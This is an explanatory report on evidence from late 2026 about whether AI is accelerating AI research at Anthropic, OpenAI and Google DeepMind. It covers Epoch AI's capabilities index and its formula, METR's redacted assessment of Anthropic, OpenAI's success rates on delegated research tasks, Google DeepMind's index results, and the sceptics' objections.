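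Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes an experiment in which 936 agents each led a study. One group of agents founded a journal and found that running the code behind papers exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text. In a blind comparison, the agents' studies scored higher than human preprints on rigour and clarity but lower on novelty. Only 20% introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 89% of the human papers. This supports the shadow reviewers' complaint about originality, although language models supplied at least some of the ratings.

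Agents do much better when someone has already defined the goal. Kirgis and colleagues cite several tasks with a fixed measure, including training small language models, on which agents have beaten human experts. Agents given such tasks may also know that a better method exists, which researchers starting a new project usually do not. In a test by the company Prime Intellect, for example, agents start from a training script that needs 3,290 steps to reach a set loss, while the latest record claim is 2,600.

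The tests will also need to be replaced regularly. SDPO is no longer a fair target for models that learned about it in training, and one of the two papers in the shadow evaluations is now public. RSI Bench has more tasks in review, and Epoch AI plans to run an expanded version of its test.

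## Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind: measuring whether AI speeds up AI development

Hidden tests such as RSI Bench measure what an agent can do alone on a research task, but not whether a company that uses such agents all day builds better models faster. Even if AI wrote most of the code, waiting for experiments or a lack of good ideas could still limit progress. In autumn 2026, evidence on this question emerged from inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three companies' evidence included a capabilities index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, and the rate at which that number was rising.

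### How many benchmarks become one number

A single benchmark rarely shows a trend over several years, because early models score close to zero on a hard one and later models soon reach the top of an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this by combining 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who took different exams. If model A took tests 1 and 2 and model B took tests 2 and 3, their results on test 2 show how the models compare, which then shows how much harder test 3 is than test 1.

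Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, e is about 2.718, and α controls how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. For example, the visual puzzle test ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and an α of 0.21, so a model with a capability of 140 should score 25% and one with a capability of 150 should score 72%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, is equally difficult but has an α of 0.08, so the same two models should score 39% and 59%.

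Epoch AI's software finds the values of C, D and α that together best fit all the known scores. It then adjusts the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The formula is essentially Elo's, as it is for METR's time horizon.

The best score from any company on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, according to Epoch AI, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. If AI starts to speed up AI research, the best score should rise faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, proposed using the index to detect such an acceleration. Google DeepMind funded the paper and some of its researchers helped write it, but Epoch AI controls the index.

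### What a steeper line can and cannot show

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a 90% acceleration in April 2024 and linked it to reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. A new training method can therefore speed up measured progress about as much as the automation of research might, so the trend alone does not reveal what caused an acceleration.

The size of the bend also depends on how the scale was built. *General capability*, an online essay, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same gain in ability as going from 85 to 100. Naam notes that about five index points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% reliability. By that rule, a straight line of 14 points a year already means the horizon doubles about every four months. "Twice as fast" on the index means twice as many points a year, and the ratio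 would be different on another scale.

The index also leans towards tasks that software can grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, all three focused on programming and mathematics. The fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their recent training at these conditions, though it had only about a year of earlier data for this measure.

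Anthropic has adapted the index. An online note titled *Epoch AI* says Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal tests with the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's. The models cannot change how the index is calculated, but the company chooses most of the tests, which outsiders cannot see.

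### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that ran the developer trials, examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had seen benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing use, records of how efficient training had become, headcounts, staff surveys and code volumes, and interviewed about 15 people. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

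The scores of Anthropic's models on the company's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judges more broadly that the company now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though its staff would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three such models, which finished training between July and October.

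METR had to look beyond the index to find the cause. It is confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not start to grow faster and so cannot explain the change. Staff interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace. METR roughly estimates that 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026 comes from AI. If Anthropic now moves at twice its old pace, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without it the company would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the line first got steeper.

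METR says it may have overestimated the acceleration because Anthropic's index concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify, the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and METR may have given too little weight to causes other than AI. It may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen further recently and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in.

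### The redactions

In return for access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. METR's full version ran to about 100 pages, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions and say which depended on missing evidence. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

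Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. This is a trade-off, since the evidence that would best show why Anthropic sped up would also be the most useful to competitors.

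METR read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", a finding outsiders could not have made without the same access.

Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check on METR's figure of 1.9. Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 146.9 in September 2025, a rise of about 13 points a year. Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, a rise of about 22 points a year, or 1.7 times as fast. But Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 161.6, and using it as the end point lowers the ratio to 1.4. Each of the recent scores is also uncertain by about three points either way. The public scores therefore suggest an acceleration, as METR's figure does, but cannot confirm its size.

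### OpenAI: success on real research requests

OpenAI measured its own progress and published the results in September and November 2026. Its main measure uses the tasks that its researchers give to coding agents. As OpenAI explained in September, the verifier is an AI classifier that estimates how long each task would take a person and judges whether the agent succeeded. The analysis leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain.

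The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed unaided doubled to 46% between March and October. For tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied a lot by type of work, according to OpenAI and the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
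| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% |

OpenAI warns that part of the overall gain may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026). Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and code for running models, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows from a tenth of requests to half, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 52%, although the agents are no better at either task. In its September report, OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, which would bias the success rate downward.

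Other figures in the two reports measure how much OpenAI uses AI, not how much faster it makes progress. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. In a survey of 101 staff, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents for three months. Staff clearly value the agents, but research may be no faster if they still have to wait for the same experiments to finish.

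OpenAI also asked where the main ideas behind its recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, researchers working on pre-training attributed all of them to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still attributed all the ideas they named to people.

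OpenAI's version of the index shows its models improving by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, 17% faster than the 14 points a year in Epoch AI's trend since late 2024. This is weak evidence of acceleration because OpenAI's models set ten of the thirteen records behind Epoch AI's trend, so the comparison is largely between OpenAI and itself over slightly different periods.

### Google DeepMind: a rise too small to be sure of

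Google DeepMind's figures come from its October safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model, which uses an index combining 92 tests. According to the Russian report *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), the index rose 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power. The company concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated its research as a whole.

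The company also consulted 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but people still had to revise about 88% of code changes. The share of changes that staff handed over completely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

The later rate is 1.3 times the earlier one, which is also the low end of METR's range for Anthropic. The difference isn't significant, but that doesn't show that nothing changed. With only about six months of data after April, the index could easily have missed a real acceleration of that size, or shown one that was only noise.

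Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led Google DeepMind since August, gave a different account in an interview with the Financial Times at the end of November. He said that recursive self-improvement was driving the recent leap in the company's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The two accounts are not strictly contradictory, because he spoke after the company had released further models, and AI can help with a lot of work without making the index rise measurably faster. But the October report is better evidence, because it included a measurement with a stated uncertainty, while coverage of the interview gives no figure for the effect.

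### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, a far higher figure than any index gave. This was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR called the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

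METR's first developer trial showed that even careful answers can be wrong, and METR gave a similar warning about its own survey in May 2026. That month, METR (2026) also reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report. It found that the survey provided little evidence about risk, citing its small sample, its coarse questions, Anthropic's framing of them and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers.

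A person who is 12 times as fast at some tasks may also be much less than 12 times as productive overall. If AI speeds up a share f of someone's work by a factor of k and leaves the rest unchanged, the total speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

With k = 12 and f = ½, the overall speedup is 1.85. Staff who thought mainly of the tasks where AI helps most could therefore honestly report a 12-fold gain even though the company moves less than twice as fast.

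The amount of code is also an imperfect measure of productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. His calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Researchers who produce twice as much still need computing power to test their work.

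### The sceptics' case and the replies

Sceptics doubt both that the index measures useful ability and that AI caused its rise. Naam makes the first argument using the companies' own data. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Time horizons estimated from index scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. METR times skilled people who don't know the project, and an insider can be up to ten times faster, which explains part of the gap but not all of it.

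This is a strong argument against reading the index as a measure of how much research AI can do alone, but a weaker one against METR's conclusion about speed. Agents can be unreliable and still improve quickly, and OpenAI's success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks nearly tripled in seven months. Anthropic's staff also told METR that most of the speed-up came from AI assisting people, not from agents working alone, so the failures in the shadow evaluations, where agents had to run whole projects, do not rule out the speed-up.

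The second argument is that Anthropic's speed-up has other explanations. When Claude Mythos Preview first appeared to be above the trend, Todd suggested three in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*: a fluke, catching up with competitors, or an unusually large one-off increase in training compute. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

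A fluke is now less likely, because the unreleased models that followed Mythos raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. METR's finding on training compute counts against the third explanation. It does not fully resolve Imas and Garicano's objection, which covers more inputs than training compute. A company can also speed up without help from AI by hiring more researchers or running more experiments.

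Anthropic's faster progress was clearly due in part to catching up. In September 2025 its best model was about three points behind GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index, and in June 2026 Fable 5 narrowly led. If Anthropic had started level with GPT-5 and reached the same score, its later pace would have been about 18 points a year rather than 22, which is 1.4 times its earlier pace rather than 1.7. Catching up would then explain nearly half of the extra speed in the public scores.

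METR's researchers do not seem to have been looking for a dramatic result. According to Mowshowitz, they had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Attributing the acceleration to AI is still the least secure part of the assessment, because it depends on interviews, on ruling out other causes and on evidence that Anthropic removed.

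### Who measured, and who could check

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the assessment | METR, using Anthropic's data and index | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| Main comparison | Anthropic's models before and after October 2025 | OpenAI's models against Epoch AI's trend | Gemini models before and after 1 April 2026 |
| Ratio of the two rates | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | 1.17, no interval given | 1.3, not significant |
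| Who saw the evidence | METR's staff, under an agreement that let Anthropic redact the report | OpenAI's staff | Google DeepMind's staff |
| What the public lacks | Most of the evidence METR found most informative | The individual tasks and the classifier's judgements on them | The size of the effect its chief described |

The three ratios can't be used to rank the companies, because each has its own index, baseline and period. At the start of their respective periods, Anthropic was behind and OpenAI already had the leading model.

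Naam considers OpenAI the most open of the three and calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible. OpenAI published the most detail, with success rates by month, task length and type of work, but no outside group has checked how its classifier judged the tasks. Anthropic published less but let METR, an outside group, examine much more, including results that contradicted Anthropic's own public risk report. Readers can analyse OpenAI's numbers but have to trust the company, and for Anthropic they have to trust METR. An outside group could remove much of this difficulty by regularly running the same private tests on all three companies' internal models and publishing the scores.
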